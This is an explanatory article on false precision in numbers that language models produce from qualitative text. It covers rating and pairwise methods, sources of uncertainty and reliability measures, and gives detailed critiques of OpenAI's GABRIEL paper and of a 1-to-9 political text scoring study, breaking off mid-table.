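# False precision when language models turn qualitative evidence into numbers

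## How a language model turns text into a number

False precision means stating a number more exactly, or with a narrower margin of error, than the evidence supports. Scientists and engineers guard against it by dropping digits beyond the precision of their instruments. The same problem arises with large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers, companies and governments give these models large amounts of writing and ask for figures, such as the share of patients who complained about waiting times, the populism of a speech on a scale from 0 to 100, or the hours that a piece of software saved. The models produce these figures in seconds, and a figure based on a rough impression looks the same as one based on careful measurement.

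Qualitative evidence is evidence in words, such as interviews, speeches, open survey answers and transcripts of people at work. Suppose a researcher has interviewed 120 nurses who left a hospital and wants to know how many left because of their shifts. The 120 transcripts are the corpus, the collection of texts under study. "Leaving because of shifts" is the construct, the idea that the number should measure. The researcher writes a codebook, a set of rules for labelling each text. For example, a transcript might count if the nurse gives shifts as a reason for leaving, but not if the nurse only complains about nights. Applying these rules to every transcript is called annotation, or coding.

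Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe a trade-off in the codebook between rules that anyone can repeat and rules that capture the concept. Counting every transcript that contains the word "shift" would give the same answer each time but would be close to useless. Asking the coder to decide why the nurse really left comes closer to the concept, but the answer depends more on the coder's judgment.

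### Five ways to get a number

The most common method is to label texts and count the labels. The model reads one transcript at a time and returns "yes" or "no", and ordinary software counts the answers and calculates the percentage. If 43 of the 120 transcripts are labeled "yes", the share is 35.8%. If someone instead pastes all the transcripts into a chat window and asks what percentage of nurses blamed their shifts, the model writes the percentage itself, possibly without counting.

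A model can also rate each text on a scale, such as 1 to 9 for how bitterly the nurse speaks about the hospital. The researcher can then average the ratings or compare them between wards.

Comparing texts in pairs avoids the scale. The model sees two transcripts and picks the more bitter one, and after many such choices a statistical model works out a score for each text. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that text *i* beats text *j* depends only on the gap between their scores *z*:

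P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*z_i*) / (e^(*z_i*) + e^(*z_j*))

Two texts with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and a text that is 2 points ahead wins about 88% of them. Adding 10 to every score leaves these win rates unchanged, so a score of 1.4 means nothing without the other texts' scores. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of texts, reaching 7,140 for 120 transcripts, and researchers usually compare only some of them.

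A model can also extract or estimate a quantity. If a nurse mentions working eleven nights in a row, the model only has to copy the eleven, but even copying can go wrong. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the input and a model sometimes returned a dose that didn't match the altered one. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text. But if the question is how many hours a better rota would have saved the nurse, and the transcript contains no such figure, the model's answer is an estimate that the reader can't check against the transcript.

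Finally, a model can state a probability, such as an 80% chance that shifts were the reason. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) point out in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model generates its statement of confidence as text, like the rest of its output. Their firm builds a rival kind of model, so they have a reason to stress this weakness, but their description of how language models work is correct on this point.

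The choice among these methods can change the answer. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether business plan A was better than business plan B, using three answer formats. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, almost always answered "no" in the yes-or-no format, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100.

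### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, or one or more digits. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text, and then the model repeats the calculation. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

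A language model generates numbers the same way it generates other text, token by token. Some models write "73" as a single token, and others write "7" and then "3". In the second case, the probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action*, 2026). If "7" has a probability of 0.5, and "3" has a probability of 0.4 after "7", then "73" has a probability of 0.2. The calculation also has to include the chance that the model stops after the first digit, because otherwise the probability of answering "7" would include the probability of answering "73". Licht and colleagues used a 1–9 scale partly to avoid this complication.

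Asking a model for a random number shows which numbers it tends to give when it has no evidence to go on. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked openly available models for a random integer and calculated the probability of every possible answer directly, without drawing samples. The probabilities should have been equal. Some of the models had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's probabilities were further from equal than those of its untuned version. One small Google model, choosing between 1 and 30 after the words "Answer: ", gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Between 1 and 100, the most probable answer was most often 42, and it was 73 in six of 33 setups. The tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten. Models that rate texts from 0 to 100, however, often give scores divisible by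 five or ten, which researchers call heaping, so the habits evidently depend on the request.

When a model answers "73", the digits are a probable continuation of everything in the prompt, given the model's training. The transcript is part of that prompt and often strongly affects the number, which is why these methods work as well as they do. The wording of the question and the lasting effects of training also influence the number, whereas a thermometer reading depends on very little besides temperature.

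There are also several ways to turn the model's answer into a score. Suppose that for one transcript a model gives "7" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1. Taking the likeliest digit gives 7. Sampling gives 7 most of the time and 3 one time in ten. Weighting each digit by its probability gives 6.9. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared these three methods on the same 32,000 ratings and found that the weighted average followed a separate measurement, taken from inside the model, more closely than the others did. A weighted score can therefore be better, but its decimal place reflects how the model spread its probability over the digits, not a finer measurement of the transcript.

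Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model's answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI lab Thinking Machines, explains that computers round as they add, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server handles together, which depends on how busy it is. In a test summarised in the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Such differences have more chance to build up when a rating follows a long passage of reasoning than when the answer is a single digit, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem most pronounced in reasoning models. Some newer models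 do not offer the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Too many digits, too narrow a margin

In the nurse example, 43 of 120 interviews is 35.8%. One interview is worth 0.8 of a percentage point, so if the model had read a single transcript the other way, the share would have been 35.0% or 36.7%. The ".8" in 35.8% is the simplest kind of false precision, a digit that implies more detail than 120 interviews can supply.

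Rounding to 36% deals with that. The researcher may then add a margin of error. If the 120 nurses are a random sample of all those who left, the usual formula for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.358 × 0.642 / 120) ≈ 0.086

or about 9 points either way, a range from 27% to 44%. "36%, plus or minus 9" looks like a modest claim, and it is far better than 35.8%. It is still false precision of another form, because the margin counts one source of error and leaves out the rest. The formula treats all 120 labels as correct. A reader who sees a margin of error will tend to assume that somebody has taken care of the uncertainty, which makes this the harder form to spot.

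### Four sources of uncertainty

The margin of 9 points covers the uncertainty from which texts happened to end up in the corpus. Halving it takes four times as many interviews, and with 12,000 nurses and the same share it would shrink to 0.9 of a point. If the corpus is the whole group of interest, because all 120 nurses who left gave an interview, this uncertainty disappears and the formula no longer applies, but the other sources of uncertainty remain.

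Labelling error occurs when the model misapplies the codebook to a transcript. Suppose the model catches 90% of the nurses who left because of shifts and wrongly flags 10% of those who did not. A true share of 32% would then come out as about 36% (0.9 × 32 gives 29 points, and 0.1 × 68 adds another 7). Interviewing 12,000 nurses would not close that gap, and would put a margin of 0.9 percentage points around the wrong figure. A larger corpus averages out random misreadings, but not systematic error, which leans in one direction or differs between groups. To measure and correct for systematic error, the researcher needs a validation sample, a random subset of the texts that people label by hand. People also make mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2026) distinguishes a model's agreement with the truth, which nobody observes, from its agreement with a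 human reference, which is all that anyone can measure.

A third source is the choice of specification, meaning all the decisions that produced the labels: the model, the prompt, the settings and the rule for reading the output. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) locates uncertainty in three steps: turning an intention into a prompt, generating the response, and interpreting it. These choices can change the result substantially. Camuffo and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025, 20 times each, which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time. Telling a model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as an investor moved the result by 69 points. The test used only one pair of business plans, and all six models are now old, so these figures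 don't show how large the effect typically is.

Few researchers would think to mention some of these choices, such as the number format of a model's internal arithmetic. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ran one model in three such formats, changing nothing else, and the two shorter formats matched the longest on only 88.4% and 89.6% of verdicts. A larger corpus doesn't help either, because it only applies the same choice to more texts. Repeating the work with other reasonable specifications at least shows how much the results depend on the choice.

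The last source is ambiguity in the text or the codebook. If a nurse says she could not manage nights any more once her mother fell ill, a coder could reasonably attribute her leaving to her shifts or to her mother's illness. A better rule can settle some of these cases in advance, but Nakamura and colleagues argue that a usable codebook always leaves some open, and that a growing corpus keeps producing new borderline texts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly separates error that comes from an ambiguous task, which is largely unavoidable, from error that better training or settings could reduce. If 12 of the 120 transcripts can fairly go either way, the share can move by 10 percentage points without anybody making a mistake. Collecting ten times as many interviews would not narrow that range if the same proportion were ambiguous.

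### How content analysts checked human coders

Content analysis, the systematic study of texts by labelling them, had to deal with differences between human readers long before language models existed. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list three things to check, which are stability, whether a coder gives the same labels again later; reproducibility, whether different coders working separately from the same instructions agree; and accuracy, whether the labels match a known standard. They regard reproducibility as the strongest check that is usually feasible. To test it, coders should label a random sample of the texts without conferring.

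The obvious measure, the percentage of texts on which coders agree, misleads. Two people who mark nearly everything "no" will agree nearly all the time without reading a word. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), Meg and Owen each mark ten items as 0 or 1, and they match on six. Their 20 marks include 14 zeros and six ones, so two of those marks drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

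The measure can also account for the distance between labels, so that a 2 against a 3 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. Hayes and Krippendorff had five coders rate 40 newspaper articles, from 0 to 3, on how likely a political challenger seemed to win. Alpha was 0.7598 when it accounted for the order of the ratings and 0.4765 when it didn't. They then recalculated the first figure on 10,000 random redraws of the judgements, and the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Even the first decimal place was uncertain, so reporting four overstated the precision.

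Alpha can be low for rare labels even when coders agree on most texts. Nakamura and colleagues recoded texts from 14 political science studies, and in four of the studies fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In those four, the human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45. With 100 texts per study, changing a single label could also shift alpha a lot. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the label was.

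Besides agreement, a good number needs accuracy, calibration, reproducibility and validity. Accuracy is closeness to the true value. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the transcripts it marks as 80% likely to be cases will turn out to be cases. Reproducibility is getting the same result again from the same material, which is harder with language models because, as Cheng and colleagues note, a company can retire the model that did the annotation. Validity is whether the number measures the construct at all. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* treats agreement between coders as a prerequisite for validity, but coders can agree completely and still measure the wrong thing. For example, coders who counted every transcript containing the word "shift" would get an alpha of 1 even if the word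 had nothing to do with the construct.

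## OpenAI's GABRIEL and ratings from 0 to 100

*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) is the most thorough recent case for treating a language model as a measuring instrument. The three researchers ran OpenAI's GPT models on more than a thousand labelling tasks and several sets of human ratings, and concluded that the models measure qualities of texts about as well as people do. Hemanth Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Elliott Mokski did the research while working there, and Andrei Shleifer is an economist at Harvard. OpenAI supported the research and sells access to the recommended models. Every model in the results tables is an OpenAI model, so the paper is evidence about GPT more than about language models in general.

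The authors used GABRIEL, a free software package that they wrote for the purpose. It takes a spreadsheet of texts, sends each one to GPT with the same instructions and writes the answer into a new column. The authors compare it to Stata, a statistics program that saves researchers the trouble of programming what they could program themselves. Much of GABRIEL's appeal is its low cost. They estimate that scoring all 240 State of the Union addresses on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with paid human readers.

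### How GABRIEL makes a rating

The researcher names an attribute, such as "populist", and can add a definition. GABRIEL's instructions tell GPT to read the whole text, judge each attribute separately and return an integer from 0 (absent) to 100 (extreme). These are some of the ratings that Asirvatham and colleagues give for short passages from State of the Union addresses:

| Passage | Patriotic | Foreign policy | Individualism | Populist | Optimism about technology |
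|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush on opportunity and the power of individuals | 52 | 7 | 74 | 10 | 0 |
| Barack Obama on Sputnik and the Moon landing | 58 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 90 |
| Harry Truman on the Kremlin | 56 | 91 | 7 | 45 | 2 |

The large differences in the table are right, since Obama's passage is clearly the one about technology and Truman's is the one about foreign affairs. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Obama's passage has 58 for patriotism and Bush's has 52, but the table has no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the six-point gap is meaningful. The quick-start example in OpenAI's *GABRIEL*, the package's documentation, rates each item once, so a researcher who follows it will not learn how much the score would change on a second run.

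GABRIEL produces scores like 67 partly because its prompt asks for them. The standard instructions include the line "Use the full range and every increment; do not round to 5s/10s" and give 19, 67 and 32 as examples of suitable scores. This instruction counters heaping on round numbers, and it makes the output look more precise. The GABRIEL paper reports no test of whether a 67 obtained this way carries more information than a 65 or a 70 would have.

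### Agreement with human raters

Most of the validation relies on the correlation coefficient, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Asirvatham and colleagues compared GABRIEL's ratings with three sets of human ratings. The first two covered the formality of about 11,000 English sentences and the politeness of a similar number of online messages. The third came from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts grade countries each year on matters such as press freedom and the independence of election officials. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the average human rating at about 0.78 for formality, 0.71 for the democracy indicators and 0.55 for politeness.

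Whether 0.55 is good depends on how well people do. The GABRIEL paper correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters, and compared the result with GPT-5's correlation with the human average. Over 23 variables (formality, politeness and 21 democracy indicators), GPT-5 matched the consensus better than a typical individual on 13, worse on 3, and about equally well on 7. On politeness, the typical person reached 0.45 and GPT-5 reached 0.52 (slightly different from 0.55 because this test used rank orders). On formality, the typical person did better, with 0.83 against GPT-5's 0.75.

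From this the authors infer that the model's correlations are about as high as they could be. That goes too far. One rater is a noisy guide to the average of five, and a good instrument could do much better than one rater. Suppose, as textbooks usually do, that the raters share an underlying judgement and each add independent noise. If one person correlates at 0.45 with the average of four others, any two people correlate at about *ρ* = 0.31. A perfect measure of the shared judgement would then correlate with the five-person average at

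√(5*ρ* / (1 + 4*ρ*)) ≈ 0.83

GPT-5's 0.52 is well short of that. GPT-5 rates politeness as well as a person does, but a single person's ratings are a poor measure of politeness.

In one of the paper's examples, five people rated the politeness of the message "No, I didn't know that. Where does this 'rule' come from?" Converted to a 0–100 scale, their ratings were 37.5, 33.3, 70.8, 12.5 and 50. GABRIEL gave the message 48. The human average is 41, with a standard error of about 10 points, so these ratings can't distinguish a 48 from a 35. The authors chose such examples to show disagreement, and most messages are presumably clearer. But the formality raters had only seven steps to choose from, so possible ratings were 16.7 points apart. Human data this coarse can confirm that a model puts sentences in a sensible order, but can hardly show that a particular sentence deserves 63 rather than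 60.

The democracy indicators raise a different problem, because GPT reads no text for them. GABRIEL supplies a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and GPT answers from what it learned in training, which could include V-Dem's published scores. The authors reply that GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model with less room to memorise, did nearly as well as GPT-5. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, averaged only 0.38 on the democracy indicators, far behind the older but larger GPT-4o at 0.65. When the models had a text to read, nano was slightly ahead of GPT-4o, and the authors cite that as evidence against memorisation. By the same reasoning, the democracy ratings depend heavily on stored knowledge, whether of history or of V-Dem itself. GPT-5 beat the typical human rater on 13 variables, and 12 of them are democracy indicators, so the comparison with individual raters contains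 little evidence about how well GPT-5 reads.

The large benchmark gives better evidence about reading. The authors started from some 317,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, and filtered them down to 338 usable ones with human labels. From these they drew 1,141 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a news article is about sport, with up to 200 texts each. GPT-5's median accuracy was 0.85. The middle half of the tasks ran from 0.71 to 0.95, and at the tenth percentile accuracy was only around 0.5, which is no better than chance if the labels are evenly split. Errors in the human labels probably explain some of those failures. Nobody hand-picked the tasks, and the median is impressive for a method with no task-specific training. A researcher with a new task still has to find out where in that range it falls. A model's own estimate of how hard a task is gives some warning, according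 to slides that Asirvatham and colleagues presented at Stanford in May 2026.

### Reworded prompts, memorised data and missing passages

Asirvatham and colleagues tested whether GABRIEL's ratings change when its instructions are reworded. They had GPT rewrite the instructions in 100 styles, including a 32-word version, one in text-message slang and one in mock-archaic English that ran to 563 words. They rated the same 300 State of the Union passages with each version and correlated the results with those of the standard prompt. The average correlation ranged from 0.76 for "isolationist" to 0.98 for "foreign policy focus", and was 0.89 or higher for eight of the ten attributes.

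They then reworded the definition of each attribute 100 times and compared the resulting ratings with those made from the attribute's name alone. For nine attributes, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. For "anger towards other party", the correlation was 0.64, perhaps because the passages contain so little anger that a few scores determine the result. They conclude that researchers need not agonise over phrasing if the concept is clear. The correlations support this for the order in which GPT ranks these passages, but they don't show whether a new wording shifts all the scores up or down. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes other studies in which a change of prompt or model reversed the sign of a result.

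To test whether GPT was recalling labels from its training data, the authors split the Hugging Face tasks by date. If it was, accuracy should drop on datasets posted after a model's training data ended. GPT-5 scored 0.814 on the 716 earlier tasks and 0.806 on the 425 later ones, a difference well within chance. The authors acknowledge that some datasets may have been online elsewhere before they reached Hugging Face, but their spot checks found little sign of this. This is a good test, and memorised labels probably explain little of the benchmark result.

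A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Asked how green a left-wing politician's speech is, it might guess from the politics without looking for anything about the environment. To test for this, the researchers had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians with no environmental content, then added two environmental paragraphs to each. The speeches averaged 93.5 for "pro environment" with the added paragraphs and 2.2 without them, a fall of 98%, while the "left wing" rating only fell from 97 to 94.

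The result was messier on real documents. GPT had searched the web and written a report on local business rules for each of some 3,000 American counties. The authors had GPT cut every environmental passage and rate the reports again for strict environmental regulation. Those ratings fell by 81%, while ratings for high business taxes changed by less than 10%. The authors attribute most of the remaining 19% to passages that GPT failed to cut, and a separate rating of leftover environmental content supports this. They also worked out a correction for shortcuts, which left the counties in much the same order. They consider the order more important than the values because most applications depend on "the relative ordering of entity ratings, not the raw value". Nearly all of the validation likewise supports only the order of the ratings, not their values.

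### Why correlation does not validate the level

Suppose human coders give three speeches 10, 20 and 30 for populism, and a model gives them 40, 60 and 80. The correlation between two sets of scores *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. The human scores lie −10, 0 and 10 from their average, and the model's lie −20, 0 and 20 from theirs. The top line comes to 400, the bottom line is √(200 × 800), which is also 400, and *r* is exactly 1. Subtracting the averages removes any difference in level, and dividing by the spread removes any difference in spread.

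The human coders and the model gave the same speech the highest populism score. But the human coders' scores average 20, with a gap of 20 points between the first speech and the last, while the model's average 60, with a gap of 40. If a newspaper counts speeches above 50 as populist, none of the three qualify under the human coders' scores and two qualify under the model's.

In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the comments that about 10,000 baseball fans wrote after a game and asked it to guess the score from 0 to 10 that each fan had just given the experience. The guesses correlated with the fans' scores at 0.82 but were 0.96 of a point too low on average. They were 1.2 points too high for the unhappiest fans and 1.6 points too low for those who gave a 7 or 8. Running the job three times didn't expose these errors, because 87% of the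 guesses were identical in all three runs and the average error was −0.96 each time.

With 10,000 fans and scores that vary this much, the usual margin of error for the average is about 0.05 points. A team that published the model's average with that margin would be off by about twenty times the margin. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, argue that the gap isn't an error, because a fan's score rates the whole day, while the comment is mostly about whatever stood out, such as the price of parking. They may well be right, but then the model's number measures something other than the fan's score, and nobody should report it as a satisfaction rating.

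The paper's best evidence on the level of GABRIEL's scores comes from a test that the authors count as a success. They had GPT write 3,000 tweets, a third about clean energy, a third about plants and landscapes and a third about wildlife, and rated them all for "pro environment". With no definition, the landscape tweets averaged 49.8 and the wildlife tweets 85.4. When the authors defined the attribute as support for clean energy only, those averages fell to 5.3 and 6.1. GPT followed the definition, as it should, and the test shows that researchers can steer the measurement. It also shows that a score of 50 for environmentalism means little without the definition, because someone who sees it in a chart with only the label will supply their own.

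The choice of scale also changes the level of the scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied only the scale's format, range and use of negative numbers across five models. After conversion to a common 0-to-1 scale, the scores shifted by about 0.10 on average, or 10 points out of 100, which is enough to move about a fifth of the texts into a different category. Giving the models a detailed rubric did not help.

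The choice of model also affects the ratings, and GABRIEL's tests compare only OpenAI models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave identical instructions to seven models from seven developers and had them score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The correlation between the models' rankings averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a measure that only required counting specific words. Averaging the seven models' scores made the rankings reliable for 10 of the 13 measures but the levels reliable for only 5. The models were cheap ones from late 2025, and Boustanifar and Mansouri report that newer, stronger models disagree less, but still a good deal.

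GABRIEL's ratings are therefore most useful for comparisons made with one model, one prompt and one scale. For example, the paper's ratings of congressional speeches since 1880 for "moral universalism", the habit of treating rights as applying to everyone alike, show the two parties close together for decades and then splitting sharply around 2008. An error that added 15 points to every speech would not affect this comparison, but one that differed between the parties or grew over time would. A correlation with human ratings of other texts can't rule out an error that varies in this way.

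Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee good performance on every task, that human labels aren't the truth, and that the evidence on language models is incomplete. Their advice on checking results has changed. In February they wrote that manual validation on a small sample helps but is unnecessary in many cases, and OpenAI's *Scaling social science research*, which announced the package, called GPT "highly accurate" at labelling while leaving the validation of results to researchers. By May, Asirvatham and colleagues had written in their slides that "Validation remains necessary". Dell and Rambachan explain why the later advice is better. They think prompting systems like GABRIEL can make the output steadier, but that models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between prompts or between models is weak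 evidence that any of them is right. They recommend a validation sample drawn from the texts being studied.

### How adoption lags fell from fifty years to five

The paper's most striking finding comes from a dataset that has no such sample. Asirvatham and colleagues wanted to know how long new technologies take to spread, and earlier datasets covered a few hundred technologies at most. They started with the titles of all 18 million English Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 nano went through the titles in batches and picked out historically significant technologies, which cut the list to about a million and then, after eleven more votes on each title, to about 200,000. GPT merged duplicates, leaving 100,000, and a closer check of each candidate left about 37,000. GPT-5 then estimated each technology's year of invention and year of wide adoption, and the difference between them is the adoption lag.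 The trend is based only on the roughly 25,000 technologies invented between 1800 and 2010.

The lag averaged 40 to 60 years in the nineteenth century and is around five for the most recent inventions. The abstract reports a tenfold decline, from about 50 years to about 5. In the paper's regression, the lag shrinks by 0.224 years for each later year of invention, with a standard error of 0.004. The standard error is small because the sample includes many technologies, and its calculation assumes that every date is correct.

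GPT-5 estimated the dates from memory, without a source document. The instructions require the "singular, precise year" of invention and forbid rounding. If the model only knows a range, it must pick the most plausible single year. The dataset therefore records uncertain dates in the same form as certain ones.

The instructions also contain worked examples. The incandescent light bulb has an invention date of 1838 and an adoption date of 1924, a lag of 86 years. Counting from Edison's lamp of 1879 would make it 45. The nuclear bomb has 1942 and 1952, though invention is defined as the first working prototype and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The iPhone has 2005 and 2012. The three lags are 86, 10 and 7 years, so the prompt shows the model the same trend toward shorter lags that the study later finds. Three examples may have had little influence on 25,000 answers. Running the extraction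 again without them would show whether they did, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

The researchers checked a sample of the dates by hand and found them accurate, but they describe the check as small and give no sample size or error rate. They also found that economic growth was higher in years when many productivity-raising technologies reached wide adoption, and that this link vanished when they moved all the adoption dates ten years earlier or later. That suggests the adoption dates aren't off by a decade as a group. The test doesn't cover invention dates, and a decade is twice the modern lag between invention and adoption.

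The 2010 cut-off reduces another problem, which is that the dataset contains only technologies that people have already adopted widely. An invention from 1850 could take 150 years to catch on and still be included, but one from 2005 had to succeed within about 20. The cut-off gives every technology at least 15 years, and the authors see no sign of distortion at the end of the series. This problem can't explain the whole trend, because the lag was already falling long before it could matter much, but it does make the last and smallest figure the least secure.

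The "tenfold" claim also depends on that figure. Elsewhere the paper gives today's lag as 5 to 10 years, and with its 40 to 60 years for the nineteenth century, the decline could be anywhere from fourfold to twelvefold. Errors of several years in individual dates would still leave a large fall, unless they ran in opposite directions for old and new technologies, but they would make the finer figures unreliable. One chart shows communication technologies taking 0.859% longer to spread than others of their time, which is about two months on a lag of 20 years, in a dataset that records only whole years.

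In their slides, the authors infer from the trend that AI "may diffuse quickly because today's technologies diffuse quickly". That inference requires only a large fall, so any ratio between four and twelve would support it equally well.

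## Scoring political texts from 1 to 9

GABRIEL's tests mostly cover one kind of request, a rating from 0 to 100. Licht and colleagues tried several ways of getting a language model to score the same political texts, and measured both how far off the scores were and whether they ranked the texts correctly.

Licht and colleagues used texts that political scientists had already studied. David Carlson and Jacob Montgomery had looked for fear in 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration, and for negativity towards the candidates in 935 television advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections. Ju Yeon Park had studied 3,499 statements from congressional committee hearings for grandstanding, which means taking positions or attacking people instead of seeking information. In each study, online workers read the texts two at a time and picked the more fearful, more negative or more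 grandstanding one. Licht and colleagues turned these choices into one score per text and used the scores as their human reference.

They then asked five openly available models from 2024 (two of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen models) to score each text directly from 1 to 9. For the survey answers, 1 meant no fear of immigration and 9 meant extreme fear. In the prompt, they told the models not to count dislike or blame as fear.

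### Scores that pile up on a few values

The larger Llama model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. This clustering, called heaping, makes averages misleading. If 60% of the advertisements get an 8 and 40% get a 1, the average is 5.2, even though none of them scored close to 5.

The models' scores also had the wrong distribution. The human scores for fear of immigration formed two even humps, one on each side of the midpoint. The Qwen models' scores were lopsided, and the Llama models' scores had two humps of unequal size. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often only moderate, even between the small and large versions of the same model.

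The authors suspect that the models learned to favor certain numbers in training. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each. That could well explain why answers cluster on round numbers when a model gives percentages or scores from 0 to 100. It's a weaker explanation for a scale from 1 to 9, which has no round numbers, and it doesn't explain why a model would pick 8 so much more often than 7. Instruction tuning may also contribute, since it usually doesn't train models to vary their answers.

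Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether such preferences cause scoring errors. They asked five small models for random numbers, recorded which digits each model favoured, and then lowered the probability of those digits when the model scored texts. When the models rated how similar two sentences were, their average rank correlation with human ratings (1 means the same order) rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from one Llama model, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47; the other four gained 0.06 or less. When the models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the correction made almost no difference. A built-in preference for certain digits seems to explain some of the scoring error, but not much of it in most models.

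Scores can also cluster on one value because of how a model interprets the concept it is scoring. When Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score company earnings calls for political risk, the Anthropic and Alibaba models gave exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls. The other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. When managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs in one call, OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call 0.75. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation, but gave 0.00 because it didn't count them as political risk. Adjusting the probabilities of favoured digits wouldn't resolve this difference in interpretation.

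*Change the Number, Change the Answer* tested five models from 2026 and found that their scores still bunched on whole numbers and in the middle of the scale. Depending on the scale, the models put 44% to 67% of sentences from news articles in the middle third of the range from left to right.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Asking a model which of two texts is more fearful avoids the digits altogether. The Bradley–Terry model then turns many such choices into scores. Written with odds instead of probabilities, its formula for two texts with scores *z_i* and *z_j* is

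ln( P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ) = *z_i* − *z_j*

If advertisement A beats B in three comparisons out of four, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, so its score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If B also beats C three times out of four, A's score is about 2.2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody compared them. Real choices contradict each other, so software searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible.

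With a language model, the answer also depends on how the prompt presents the pair. Licht and colleagues therefore ran each pair four times, swapping the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2", the order of the texts, or both. In one example, the model gave a text a 99.6% chance of being the more extreme one. That fell to 30% with the labels swapped, 80% with the order reversed, and 65% with both changes. The average is 69%, but someone who had run only the original prompt would have reported near-certainty. The workers had compared 9,489 pairs of advertisements, so running each pair four times takes nearly 38,000 prompts, against 935 for direct scoring.

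Because Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, rescaling them from 0 to 1 gives the calmest survey answer 0 and the most fearful 1, whether the respondents as a group were mildly uneasy or terrified. The scores therefore can't show that Americans are "0.6 afraid" of immigration. They can show that fear has risen since an earlier survey only if both surveys' answers were part of the same set of comparisons. The human reference has the same limitation, since it comes from the same method.

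### Averaging over the digits

Instead of keeping only the likeliest digit, Licht and colleagues weighted each digit by its probability and took the average. If *p*₁ is the probability of the token "1", and so on, the score is

*s* = (1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + 9 × *p*₉) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₉)

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't digits from 1 to 9. Here is an invented example with two survey answers:

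| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Likeliest digit | Weighted average |
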